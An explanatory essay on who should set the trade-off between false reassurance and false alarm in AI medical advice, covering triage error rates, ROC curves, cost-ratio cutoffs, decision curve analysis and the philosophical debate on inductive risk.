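# Who should set the balance between false reassurance and false alarm in AI advice

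## The two ways advice can be wrong and how each is counted

An AI advisor is an AI system that recommends what a person should do and leaves the action to that person. A chatbot that answers questions about symptoms is one example. Someone who has been short of breath since the evening and feels it getting worse at two in the morning might ask it whether to go to hospital. The cause may be a clot in the lung or a failing heart, for which a delay of hours can be fatal, or a chest cold or a panic attack, which can wait. The advisor has only a few typed sentences to go on and cannot examine the person.

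Advice on whether to act urgently or wait has four possible outcomes. It is right if it recommends urgent action to someone who needs it, or waiting to someone who does not. A false reassurance is advice to wait given to someone who needs urgent action, and a false alarm is advice to act urgently given to someone who does not need to. Reducing one error usually increases the other, so every advisor strikes some balance between them. Who should choose that balance is open to dispute. The candidates include the person asking, the company that built the system, the organisation that deploys it, professional bodies, regulators, courts and the public.

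Triage means sorting patients by how ill or injured they are to decide what care each gets and how soon. Its terms are useful here because trauma and emergency services already count both errors, as undertriage (sending a patient to too low a level of care) and overtriage (sending a patient to too high a level).

### A thousand people asking

As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people with worsening breathlessness consult the same advisor, and 100 of them need urgent action.

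| | Need urgent action | Do not need it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor recommends going now | 80 | 180 | 260 |
| Advisor recommends waiting | 20 | 720 | 740 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all people asking who need urgent action, here 10%. Sensitivity is the share of people in danger whom the advisor sends to hospital, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people not in danger whom it tells to wait, here 720 out of 900, also 80%. Sensitivity and specificity are each calculated down a column, which groups people by whether they are actually in danger, and nobody knows that when the person asks.

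The person asking knows only the advice, so they have to read along a row of the table. Of the 260 alarms, 180 are false, or 69%. Of the 740 reassurances, 20 are false, or 2.7%. Medical papers usually report the share of alarms that are right (the positive predictive value, here 31%) and the share of reassurances that are right (the negative predictive value, here 97.3%). An advisor that is correct for 80% of each group can be wrong in more than two thirds of its alarms because people who are not in danger outnumber those who are by nine to one.

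Predictive values change with prevalence. If only 10 of the 1,000 needed urgent action, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 8 correct alarms and 198 false ones, so 96% of alarms would be wrong. Sensitivity and specificity vary less, but they can still change. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) warn in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* that a test developed where a disease is common will typically have lower sensitivity and higher specificity where it is rare.

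Real callers with this complaint are harder to sort than the invented ones. *Accuracy of urgency allocation in patients with shortness of breath* (Spek, Venekamp and colleagues, 2024) followed 1,833 adults who rang two Dutch out-of-hours services about breathlessness. Of these, 16.6% turned out to have a life-threatening condition. Nurses there use the Netherlands Triage Standard, a computer tool that turns the answers to a handful of questions into an urgency level. Its sensitivity was 56% and its specificity 61%. Callers given a low urgency still had a 13% chance of a life-threatening condition, not much below the 16.6% for all callers. However, "low urgency" covered everything from telephone advice to a response within three hours, and most of the callers whom the tool missed were in the three-hour group. When an advisor can give several answers, its sensitivity can't be calculated until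 someone decides which of them count as urgent.

Somebody must also decide which people count as having been in danger. Spek, Venekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Development and internal validation of a diagnostic prediction model for life-threatening events*, found no universal list of life-threatening conditions, so they drew up their own and had a panel of GPs rule on unexpected diagnoses. The choice of definition can change the error rates considerably. When Lossius, Rehn and colleagues (2012), in *Calculating trauma triage precision*, applied eight definitions of "major trauma" to the same 1,384 Norwegian patients, undertriage ranged from 13% to 28% and overtriage from 58% to 89%. The extremes came mostly from definitions that did not score injuries anatomically. Adding further criteria to an anatomical score made little difference.

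An error rate also depends on which group of patients it is a share of. *A prospective stepped wedge cohort evaluation of the new national trauma team* (Linder, Holmberg and colleagues, 2019) compared old and new Swedish rules for when a hospital should call out its specialists to meet an injured patient. Under the old rules, hospitals did not call out the full team for 50 severely injured patients. Those 50 were 4.8% of the 1,037 patients who did not get the full team, and 53.8% of the 93 patients who were severely injured. Both percentages are called undertriage. In the breathlessness table, the corresponding percentages are 2.7% and 20%.

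Overtriage has the same ambiguity. *Evaluating performance and potential clinical benefit*, a study of a Swedish injury-prediction model on Norwegian patients, defines it as the share of people without severe injuries whom the model flags, which is 1 minus specificity and would be 20% in the table. Lossius and colleagues define it as the share of alarms that are false, which would be 69%. Rehn, Eken and colleagues (2009), in *Precision of field triage in patients brought to a trauma centre*, explain why trauma researchers often prefer the second definition. A large hospital sees a huge, ill-defined group of patients with minor injuries whom nobody would consider for a trauma team, and including them would make specificity look very high. A chatbot's specificity would be inflated in the same way if the total included questions about obviously minor complaints.

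### The ROC curve and the operating point

Both kinds of error occur because the same evidence can appear whether or not there is a problem. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this with eye pressure, a sign of glaucoma. In its simplified example, healthy eyes range from 0 to 40 units and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. Wherever a doctor sets the cutoff within that range, some diseased eyes will fall below it or some healthy ones above it, and usually both.

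An AI advisor can work in the same way. It estimates the probability of danger from what the person has typed, and recommends urgent action when the estimate is above some cutoff. Suppose the advisor in the table had a cutoff of 10%. Lowering it to 3% turns some reassurances into alarms. Some of the people newly alarmed are in danger, but many more are not. The table below compares the result with that of a different, more skilful advisor, again for 1,000 people of whom 100 need urgent action.

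| | Original advisor, cutoff 10% | Same advisor, cutoff 3% | More skilful advisor, cutoff 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 95% | 95% |
| Specificity | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| False reassurances | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| False alarms | 180 | 450 | 180 |
| Share of alarms that are false | 69% | 83% | 65% |
| Share of reassurances that are false | 2.7% | 1.1% | 0.7% |

The ROC curve ("receiver operating characteristic", a term from electronic signal detection) shows every such result that one advisor can reach. The vertical axis is sensitivity. The horizontal axis is the share of people not in danger who get a false alarm, which is 1 minus specificity. Each cutoff gives one point. An advisor that never recommends urgent action is in the bottom left corner, with no false alarms and no one in danger warned, and one that always recommends it is in the top right. As the cutoff falls from 100% to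 zero, the point moves along an arc from the first corner to the second. The operating point is the point for the advisor's present cutoff.

The first two columns of the table are operating points on the same curve. The advisor is more cautious at 3% than at 10%, but no better at telling a clot from a cold. The third column is on a higher curve because the more skilful advisor misses 5 people rather than 20 for the same 180 false alarms.

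The area under the curve, a common summary of skill, is the probability that the advisor gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen person in danger than to a randomly chosen person who is not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. Because the cutoff doesn't affect it, the area under the curve is a fair measure of skill, but it doesn't show how many people a deployed advisor will wrongly reassure.

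Swets and colleagues report an experiment in which only skill changed. General radiologists read mammograms in their usual way and then, months later, with a checklist of features and a computer's estimate of the probability of cancer. The area under the curve rose from 0.81 to 0.87. With false alarms held at 20% of the women without cancer, the share of cancers found rose from 67% to 80%. The radiologists could instead have kept finding 67% of cancers and cut false alarms from 20% to 8%. Greater skill improves the available trade-offs between the two errors, but it doesn't determine which one to choose.

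Spek and colleagues (2025) reported results for one statistical model of their breathless callers at different cutoffs, so only the level of caution changed. The model used age, gender, the circumstances of the call and four symptoms. With a cutoff of 10%, it had a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 48%. At 25% the figures were 54% and 82%, and at 50% they were 13% and 97%. Because a model's sensitivity depends on the cutoff, Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, object to papers that report sensitivity without naming the cutoff.

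A single operating point for each of two advisors may therefore not show which is more skilful. If one misses fewer emergencies but raises more false alarms, it may simply be more cautious, and only the curves can show whether it is also more skilful. The comparison is easier when one advisor does better on both counts. At a cutoff of 17%, the Dutch model's sensitivity and specificity were both 69%, compared with 56% and 61% for the Netherlands Triage Standard. That looks like a real gain in skill, but the researchers built and tested the model on the same set of calls, made during the COVID-19 pandemic, and they want it checked on later callers before anyone relies on it.

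### Cutoff, cost ratio and target error rate

People use the word "threshold" for three quantities that are easy to confuse.

The cutoff is the estimated probability of danger above which the advisor recommends urgent action. Its effect depends on calibration, which is how closely the estimated probabilities match how often the event happens. If an advisor is well calibrated, about 30 of every 100 people with an estimate of 30% are in danger. If a fault halved every estimate, the ranking of people by risk would stay the same, and so would the ROC curve, but a cutoff of 10% would now flag only people whose estimate used to be above 20%. The operating point would move towards more false reassurances even though nobody had changed the cutoff.

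The cost ratio is a value judgement about how many times worse a false reassurance is than a false alarm. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) describes a ratio of ten as treating a missed emergency as ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit. A ratio below one would mean that avoiding unnecessary visits matters more than catching every emergency. The higher the ratio, the lower the cutoff should be. In the table, lowering the original advisor's cutoff from 10% to 3% prevents 15 false reassurances and adds 270 false alarms, or 18 false alarms for each false reassurance avoided. Of those two cutoffs, someone with a cost ratio of ten would choose 10%, and someone with a ratio of thirty would choose 3%.

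A target error rate is a stated limit on how often one kind of error may occur, such as "no more than 5% of people in danger may be told to wait". Trauma services use such limits, which are attractive because nobody has to put a figure on the harms. Huang (2026), in *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification*, points out that some consequences of a wrong test result, such as anxiety and pain, are hard to quantify precisely, and that the clinical practice is instead to fix the accuracy for one group and then make it as high as possible for the other. The designer chooses the cutoff that meets the limit. The study of the Swedish injury model, for example, used the cutoff that produced 5% undertriage.

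A cutoff that meets the target on past cases may miss it on new ones. In Huang's simulations, classifiers tuned to 95% sensitivity on the data used to build them fell below 95% on average on new cases, because the tuning had partly fitted chance features of the original sample. The statistical review *Imbalanced classification* (2020) gives the same warning. Designers can correct for this by aiming to meet the target on average or by adding a margin so that they meet it with high probability, and a target is incomplete unless it specifies which of these it requires.

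A target error rate also doesn't specify how many false alarms are acceptable in meeting it. In the table, the cautious advisor and the skilful one both meet a 5% limit on false reassurances among people in danger, but the cautious one gives 450 false alarms and the skilful one 180. The trade-off also depends on how many of the people asking are in danger. If 100 in 1,000 are, raising the original advisor's sensitivity from 80% to 95% adds 18 false alarms for each false reassurance avoided. If only 10 in 1,000 are, it adds 198. An organisation that keeps its target fixed as danger becomes rarer among its users is in effect treating one false reassurance as equal to many more false alarms than before. To keep that ratio fixed, it would have to let sensitivity fall.

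## How the harm of each error fixes the cutoff

A short calculation turns a cost ratio into a cutoff. Let M be the cost of a false reassurance: how much worse off a person in danger is after advice to wait than after advice to go. Let F be the cost of a false alarm: how much worse off a person who is not in danger is after advice to go than after advice to wait. Both costs compare the wrong advice with the right advice for the same person. If the advisor estimates the probability of danger as p, the steps are:

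1. Advice to wait is wrong with probability p, so its expected cost is p × M.
2. Advice to go is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F.
3. Going is the better advice when (1 − p) × F is less than p × M.
4. Rearranging gives p > F/(F + M), so the cutoff is F/(F + M).

The cutoff depends only on M/F, the ratio of the harm of a missed case to the harm of a false alarm. At a ratio of 1 the cutoff is 1/2, or 50%. At 10 it is 1/11, about 9%, and at 100 it is 1/101, about 1%. Someone with a 5% chance of a clot in the lung should therefore wait if the ratio is 10 and go to hospital if it is 100.

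The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published this rule in 1975 for deciding whether to treat a patient when no further test is available. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates it as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease (M here) and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not (F here). The paper adds that clinicians have rarely used the rule, partly because its thresholds often look implausibly far from the ones doctors act on.

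The harms can be measured in any unit, as long as they are all in the same one. In an example about surgery for suspected ovarian cancer, Wynants and colleagues use the percentage of patients who die or become severely ill. Kaivanto and Steel (2019), in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*, take dollar costs for lead poisoning from an earlier study. Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, quote an example about colorectal cancer that uses arbitrary points.

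| | Ovarian cancer (%) | Lead poisoning ($) | Colorectal cancer (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a missed case | 95 | 6,159 | 100 |
| Cost of a case found | 15 | 4,361 | 11 |
| Cost of unnecessary action | 5 | 168 | 1 |
| Cost of rightly doing nothing | 0 | 63 | 0 |
| M (missed minus found) | 80 | 1,798 | 89 |
| F (unnecessary minus nothing) | 5 | 105 | 1 |
| Cost ratio | 16 | 17 | 89 |
| Cutoff | 5.9% | 5.5% | 1.1% |

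The subtractions matter because finding a disease doesn't remove all its harm. Kaivanto and Steel point out that if no treatment helped, M would be close to zero however deadly the disease was. For the breathless person, M is the extra harm caused by delay.

M also has to match the definition of danger. Suppose a person has a 10% chance of a clot, one untreated clot in five is fatal, and treatment prevents those deaths. The advisor can multiply the 10% probability of a clot by a harm of one fifth of a death, or the 2% probability of a fatal clot by a harm of one death. If it multiplies the 2% by the one fifth, it discounts twice for nonfatal clots and underestimates the expected harm by a factor of five. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn of this double counting when doctors define a disease by the outcome that treatment is meant to prevent.

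### The same rule on the ROC curve

The rule also picks out a point on the ROC curve. Lowering the cutoff slightly raises sensitivity, which helps people in danger, and raises the share of other people who get a false alarm. The gain is M × prevalence × the rise in sensitivity. The loss is F × (1 − prevalence) × the rise in the false-alarm share. Lowering the cutoff is worthwhile until the two are equal, which happens where the slope of the curve is

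(F/M) × (1 − prevalence)/prevalence.

For the invented advisor with 100 people in danger among 1,000, the second factor is 900/100, or 9. The target slope is therefore 0.9 if a missed danger is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, and 0.3 if it is thirty times as harmful. Lowering that advisor's cutoff from 10% to 3% raises sensitivity by 15 points and the false alarm rate by 30 points, an average slope of 0.5. Because 0.5 is above 0.3 but below 0.9, the lower cutoff suits a ratio of thirty but not one of ten.

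Prevalence appears in the slope but not in F/(F + M) because a well-calibrated estimate already reflects it. When danger is rarer, the same symptoms give a lower estimate, so fewer people have estimates above the same cutoff.

### Fixing the ratio or fixing the error rate

The slope formula also shows how much a fixed cost ratio and a fixed target error rate conflict when prevalence changes. The table below follows the same invented advisor, assuming that it stays well calibrated and that its ROC curve has the standard shape for bell-shaped distributions. The implied cost ratio is the one that would make the chosen operating point the best.

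| People asking who are in danger | Sensitivity if the cost ratio stays at 9 | False-alarm share if the cost ratio stays at 9 | Implied cost ratio if sensitivity stays at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 95% | 48% | 2.3 |
| 10% | 80% | 20% | 9 |
| 1% | 28% | 1% | 99 |

The fixed ratio of harms keeps the cutoff at 10% throughout. The fixed target makes the advisor look equally safe in every group, but the ratio of harms it implies changes more than fortyfold, and nobody has to announce or even notice the change.

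Neither policy is obviously right. When 1% of users are in danger, that is 10 people in every 1,000. The AI falsely reassures about 7 of them under the fixed ratio and 2 under the fixed target, but the fixed target produces about 186 more false alarms. Someone who finds the 7 unacceptable is in effect saying that a ratio of 9 was too low. The fixed target is easier to check, because this requires only a sample of people who were in danger and no estimate of how common danger is.

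Kaivanto and Steel show the best cutoff shifting with prevalence in the same way, using a cost ratio of 400 for tuberculosis. The ratio comes from a 1971 study, which obtained it by asking about the value of right and wrong diagnoses, including their value to the doctor's own self-esteem and reputation. They apply it to a hypothetical test of modest accuracy. At a prevalence of 0.05%, the best cutoff catches 14% of cases and gives false alarms to 2% of healthy people. At 0.87%, the prevalence in Lusaka province in Zambia in 2009, it catches 96% of cases and gives false alarms to 78% of healthy people.

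Kaivanto and Steel also work backwards from the convention in many sciences that a test may give a false positive no more than 5% of the time. With an accurate test (an area under the ROC curve of 0.92), the 5% limit is optimal only if the slope formula comes to 3.63. That value means a false positive is 3.6 times as bad as a miss if half of all hypotheses are true, but a miss is 2.5 times as bad as a false positive if one in ten is true. So the same limit can be optimal under opposite views of which error is worse. They note that these values would justify the limit but need not be why anyone adopted it.

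### Comparing tools before anyone agrees on a ratio

People who disagree about the cost ratio can still agree on which tool is better. The statisticians Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced a method for finding out in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). It uses net benefit, which counts correct alarms and subtracts false ones at an exchange rate set by the cutoff t:

net benefit = correct alarms/n − (false alarms/n) × t/(1 − t),

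where n is the number of people and t/(1 − t) equals F/M. With a cutoff of 10%, the invented advisor gives 80 correct alarms and 180 false ones per 1,000 people. Nine false alarms cancel one correct alarm, so the net benefit is 80 − 20 = 60 per 1,000. That is as good as finding 60 people in danger and alarming nobody else.

A decision curve plots a tool's net benefit at every cutoff in a plausible range, alongside lines for alarming everyone and alarming no one. The tool is worth using at a given cutoff only if its net benefit there is higher than both lines. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, drew a decision curve for 740 men whose doctors had recommended a prostate biopsy, 192 of whom had cancer. They thought that a very risk-averse man might want a biopsy at a 10% risk, and that few men would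 wait for a 50% risk, since that would mean considering an unnecessary biopsy as bad as a missed cancer. They took 10% to 40% as one plausible range. Throughout it, their statistical model had a higher net benefit than biopsying every man or biopsying none, so a man who considered a missed cancer 9 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy and a man who considered it 1.5 times as bad could both prefer the model.

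The table applies the same arithmetic to the Dutch callers with breathlessness, 16.6% of whom had a life-threatening condition. It uses the published sensitivity and specificity of the Netherlands Triage Standard and of the newer statistical model.

| Net benefit per 1,000 callers | Cutoff 10% (ratio 9) | Cutoff 25% (ratio 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical model | 100 | 40 |
| Netherlands Triage Standard | 57 | −15 |
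| High urgency for everyone | 73 | −112 |
| High urgency for no one | 0 | 0 |

The triage standard does better than giving every caller high urgency, or giving it to no one, only at ratios between about 3.5 and 7. At a ratio of 9 it would be better to give every caller high urgency, and at a ratio of 3 it would be better to give it to no one. The calculation is harsh on the standard because it counts a response within three hours as a reassurance. It also assumes that a service could respond urgently to every caller without slowing down for any of them. The statistical model's figures are probably too favorable, because its developers tested it on the same calls they used to build it.

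Decision curves can also cross, so one tool is better for people with high ratios and another for people with low ratios. *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* (Quintana, Schmid and colleagues, 2025) handles this by averaging net benefit over the range of cutoffs, weighting each by how many decision-makers hold it. The average ranks one tool best overall, but somebody has to decide whose cutoffs to include in the weights.

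### When the probabilities are wrong

The rule assumes that stated probabilities are accurate, but those of language models are often poorly calibrated. Rothblum and Yona ask what to do when estimates may be off by a known amount. In their example, failing to treat someone who needs it is 19 times as harmful as treating someone who doesn't, so the cutoff is 5% and a patient with an estimated risk of 4% would go untreated. If the true risk is higher than the estimate, withholding treatment could be a serious mistake, while treating someone whose true risk is lower does little harm. They look for the cutoff that minimizes the worst possible regret, where regret is the net benefit lost compared with the best cutoff in hindsight.

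If the true risk at each estimate may differ from that estimate by up to e, a low cutoff t stays as it is when it is above e, falls to 2t − e when it is between e/2 and e, and falls to zero when it is below e/2, so that the advisor alarms everyone. A 5% cutoff therefore stays at 5% if the error is at most 4 percentage points, drops to 2% if it may be 8 points, and drops to zero if it may be 10. If false reassurance is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, the cutoff is about 1%, and a possible error of 2 points lowers it to zero. An advisor that treats false reassurance as far more harmful than a false alarm therefore needs very accurate estimates of small risks to have a basis for reassuring anyone.

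Rothblum and Yona tested the idea on 2,159 patients with brain injuries, 23% of whom died within six months. They trained a model without data on which patients had been short of oxygen. For those patients, the estimates were less well calibrated, and at some cutoffs using the model was worse than treating everyone the same way. A more cautious cutoff, from a version of the method based on average error, effectively removed that harm. But when the model was well calibrated, the version based on the largest error often reduced net benefit. Overestimating the error also reduced net benefit when there was plenty of training data. So whoever adjusts the cutoff needs a realistic idea of how wrong the estimates are.

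### When there are more than two kinds of advice

Most advisors have more options than hospital or home. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer extended their rule to a doctor who can withhold treatment, order a test, or treat without testing. The extended rule has two cutoffs, and the doctor withholds treatment below the lower one, tests between them, and treats above the upper one.

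An invented example shows how a middle option changes the advice. Suppose an unnecessary emergency visit does 10 points of harm and an unnecessary GP appointment the next day does 1. For a person in danger, staying at home adds 100 points of harm compared with going to hospital at once, and waiting for the GP adds 30. If home and hospital are the only options, the cutoff for hospital is a 9% chance of danger (10/110). With the GP available, home is best below 1.4%, hospital is best above 23%, and the GP is best in between. The GP appointment therefore replaces plain reassurance for someone with a 5% chance of danger, and a hospital visit for someone with a 15% chance.

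So such an advisor needs a separate cost ratio for each boundary, and these ratios depend heavily on how much harm a day's delay does. Quintana and colleagues faced a similar problem with tools that grade dehydration among patients in Bangladesh. They split the grades into a series of yes-or-no questions, calculated net benefit for each, and combined the results with "importance weights". Those weights are value judgements, as is the cost ratio for each question.

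### When the harms differ between people

M and F are averages, and the actual harms can differ greatly between users. An unnecessary trip to hospital does little harm to someone who lives across the road and has free care, but far more to someone who must pay for an ambulance or leave children alone. If M is 50 times F for one user and 5 times F for another, their cutoffs are 2% and 17%. Any single cutoff will give at least one of them the wrong advice for some estimates between those two figures. At an estimated 8%, for example, the first should go and the second should wait.

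Djulbegovic and colleagues account for such differences by multiplying the harm of treatment by the weight the patient gives it relative to the harm of the disease. In their formula, a patient who minds the side effects twice as much has a threshold twice as high. Wynants and colleagues conclude that a universal cutoff is often impossible to calculate, because costs also vary between health systems and reliable data on them are scarce. When there is time to talk, they would rather give patients the estimated risk and let them set their own thresholds, but they accept that emergencies leave little time for this.

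Getting a ratio from each person may be hard. *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality* (Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment that asked people to put a price on warning signals with different rates of each error. The prices responded too little to the costs of those errors, and the pattern best fitted people who did not distinguish false positives from false negatives.

### When one error leads to another

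The calculation treats each piece of advice separately, which fails, for example, when patients compete for the same care. Wynants and colleagues note that where waiting lists are long, false positives delay treatment for patients who need it, so F should be higher. F then depends on how many false alarms the advisor is already giving, so nobody can set it by looking at one person at a time.

False alarms may also teach people to ignore warnings. Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, tested this "cry-wolf effect" on 2,000 UK residents. In each of a game's ten seasons, participants had 500 points, which an extreme season would wipe out. They saw a forecast, stated how much they would pay for full protection, and then learned what the season had been like.

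For the first nine seasons, one group received accurate forecast probabilities but still had false alarms in 13% of seasons. A second group received forecasts that overstated the risk and had false alarms in 48% of seasons. A third received forecasts that understated the risk and had extreme seasons without warning in 47%. In the tenth season, all three groups received accurate forecasts, and the researchers compared what people would pay.

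| Forecasts in the first nine seasons | Average offer after a warning | Average offer after no warning |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 330 | 170 |
| Many false alarms | 305 | 170 |
| Many missed alarms | 349 | 202 |

Frequent false alarms lowered the response to a warning by 25 points, or about 8%, which is a small effect (0.2 standard deviations) for a large difference in false alarms. The researchers assigned people to the groups in rotation, so the forecasts very likely caused the drop. However, only a few pounds were at stake, and none of the participants were ill.

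Medical studies involve real stakes but are less controlled. Miglioretti (2024), in *False-Positive Results and Return to Screening Mammography*, describes a study of more than 3.5 million American mammograms. After a correct all-clear, 77% of women came back for another screening within 30 months. After a false positive, 67% came back if they had been advised to have a biopsy, and 61% if they had been advised to have another mammogram in six months. After two false positives in a row with the six-month advice, 56% came back. The women who had false positives may have differed in other ways, and some who did not return may have had mammograms elsewhere. *Predictors of re-attendance at biennial screening mammography following a false positive referral* followed 13,597 Dutch women after a false positive. Of these, 81.2% returned to the screening programme, or 91.3% if mammograms done as clinical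 follow-up are counted.

In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, people watching road scenes ignored the warning sounds once some were false alarms, even when the warnings were fairly reliable. Earlier simulator studies conflict on whether more false alarms make drivers comply less.

How much people rely on an AI advisor after a false alarm may depend heavily on whether they find out that it was false. In the four experiments reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants matched their reliance to the quality of the advice only when they learned the right answers. People whom an advisor sends to hospital usually learn whether the alarm was false, and those who ignore the advice and recover may also conclude, rightly or wrongly, that it was.

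The rule can account for this effect with a larger F. Suppose that each false alarm lowers by one percentage point the chance that a person will heed a later, correct alarm, and that one person in ten will someday need one. This adds 0.01 × 0.1 × M, or a thousandth of M, to F. If the ratio of M to F was 10, it hardly changes, and a ratio of 100 falls to 91. A ratio of 1,000 falls to 500, which doubles the cutoff from 0.1% to 0.2%. Lost trust therefore matters most to people who would accept almost any number of false alarms to save one life, because some of those alarms will eventually lead to deaths.

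## Why choosing a cutoff is a value judgement, and what would entitle someone to make it

The formula F/(F + M) gives a cutoff once someone has decided how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss, but an advisor's data can't settle that comparison. Records of past patients can show how many people with certain symptoms had a clot and how many of those who waited died, but not how many unnecessary trips to hospital are worth making to prevent one of those deaths. Philosophers of science have long argued over whether experts must make such judgements themselves or can leave them to the people they advise. They call the problem inductive risk, a term Carl Hempel introduced in 1965 for the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

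### Rudner's argument

The philosopher Richard Rudner gave the argument its best-known form. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, wanted something stronger than the usual observations that scientists choose which problems to study and that they have human biases. Critics could answer that choosing a problem comes before the science begins, and that bias is a fault to be reduced. Rudner tried to show that value judgements belong to the method itself:

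1. Scientists, in their work as scientists, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. So a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence for it is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. So scientists make value judgements in their work as scientists.

He illustrates the fourth step with two examples. People would want to be very sure before accepting that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a poison, but they would need much less certainty to accept that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles is sound.

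An AI advisor that tells someone to wait until morning accepts the hypothesis that the person is not in danger. The formula for the cutoff is an exact version of Rudner's fourth step. If false reassurance is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, for example, the advisor should be at least 91% sure that the person is safe before telling them to wait.

Rudner was describing what accepting a hypothesis logically involves, and he left it to sociologists and psychologists to find out what scientists think about while they work. A developer may leave a cutoff at 50% because the software came that way. The advisor will still weight the two errors equally, even if nobody ever judged them equally bad. Research has similar defaults. Rudner quotes a statistician of the time, A. C. Rosander, who wrote that there was "nothing sacred" about the customary significance levels, which had become established through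 use. In Rudner's view, scientists who leave such choices unexamined make them haphazardly and come no closer to objectivity.

### Jeffrey's reply

Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, accepted most of this reasoning but rejected its first premise. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), he argued that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses and leave other people to act on them. Suppose a batch of polio vaccine may contain active virus. A doctor inoculating a child needs to be surer that the batch is safe than a vet inoculating a pet monkey. If a scientist declares the batch safe or unsafe, the verdict may suit one of them and mislead the other. Applying the strictest standard to everyone doesn't solve the problem, because it is too strict for every less demanding use. If the scientist reports a probability instead, the doctor and the vet can each apply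 their own standard.

People who consult an AI advisor can differ in the same way. The two users in the earlier example had cutoffs of 2% and 17%, so they needed opposite advice at a risk of 8%, but the 8% figure is equally useful to both.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that to report a probability of 12% is to accept the hypothesis that it is 12%, so reporting it already requires a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities. But he considered Rudner's objection one of the weightiest against his own view, and conceded that such difficulties might be fatal to it. He also admitted that his view didn't resemble ordinary science, since textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws without giving them a probability.

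The two philosophers would agree more about AI advisors than about laws of physics. Jeffrey's main complaint was that a law bears on countless decisions with different stakes, so how bad it is to be wrong about the law depends on the decision. He accepted that in factory quality control the context usually makes clear which action is at issue. The advice "go to hospital now" recommends one action to one person, and on either philosopher's account it depends on a value judgement. They would still disagree about whether the advisor should recommend an action or give only the probability.

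### Value judgements behind the probability

Later critics of Jeffrey have argued that values influence the probability itself. The most influential is the philosopher Heather Douglas, whose *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) makes two arguments against leaving the users of science to weigh the consequences of error. First, people treat what scientists tell them as authoritative, so a scientist can foresee that a mistake will do harm and shares responsibility for it. Second, scientists risk error long before they report a result, when they choose methods, classify evidence and interpret data, and the people who use the result never see those choices.

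Her main example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical fed dioxin to rats. Regulators relied heavily on its slides of liver tissue from female rats. Pathologists have evaluated the same slides at least three times and counted different numbers of tumours each time. For the third evaluation, in 1990, the paper industry commissioned seven pathologists, who could not readily agree and settled the classifications by majority vote. Their count led Maine to relax its regulation of dioxin. A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will miss some cancers and make dioxin look safer than it is, while calling them all malignant will make it look more dangerous.

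Hiding from the pathologists which rats had received dioxin would normally help, because any bias would then affect all the groups alike. Here it could not work fully, because the livers of rats given the two higher doses showed visible signs of poisoning, and most of the borderline growths were in those livers.

The same thing can happen when developers build an AI advisor from past cases. Somebody has to label each case as an emergency or not, and some cases are borderline. If the labellers tend to call those cases emergencies, every probability the advisor later gives will be higher. The probabilities also depend on how an emergency is defined. A 12% chance under the Dutch researchers' list of life-threatening conditions might be 8% or 15% under another list.

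Douglas limits her claim in two ways. Scientists have little need to weigh the consequences of an error when they are nearly certain, or when the error would affect nobody outside the research. Values also never count as evidence, so wanting a chemical to be safe is no reason to believe that it is.

Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, extends the argument to software that sorts cases into two classes. A developer can set one penalty for each false positive and another for each false negative. Training then adjusts the model to minimise the total penalty, so different penalties produce different models from the same data. Leaving the penalties equal is risky when danger is rare. An advisor that told all 1,000 people in the breathlessness example to wait would be right 90% of the time but miss all 100 emergencies. Karaca concludes that building such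 models involves value judgements. He does agree with Jeffrey that measuring how well a finished model fits a given set of test cases requires no value judgement, while deciding whether the fit is good enough for some use does.

Karaca's conclusion doesn't hold for every design. A developer can train a model to estimate probabilities as accurately as possible and apply the cutoff afterwards. The cost ratio then enters only at the last step, which is roughly the division of labour that Jeffrey wanted. Douglas's point about labels and definitions still applies, because they affect the probabilities however carefully the developer separates the steps. Sterkenburg (2025) takes a similar position in *Values in machine learning*. He finds some arguments that learning algorithms must contain value judgements too hasty, but accepts that putting the algorithms into practice inevitably involves such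 judgements.

Philosophers have not settled the general dispute. Henschen (2021) holds in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* that Douglas and others have failed to refute Jeffrey, and Hatchwell defends Jeffrey's reply anew in *Individual values and inductive risk*. Dressel argues that an ideal reasoner would not have to use such values but sometimes should.

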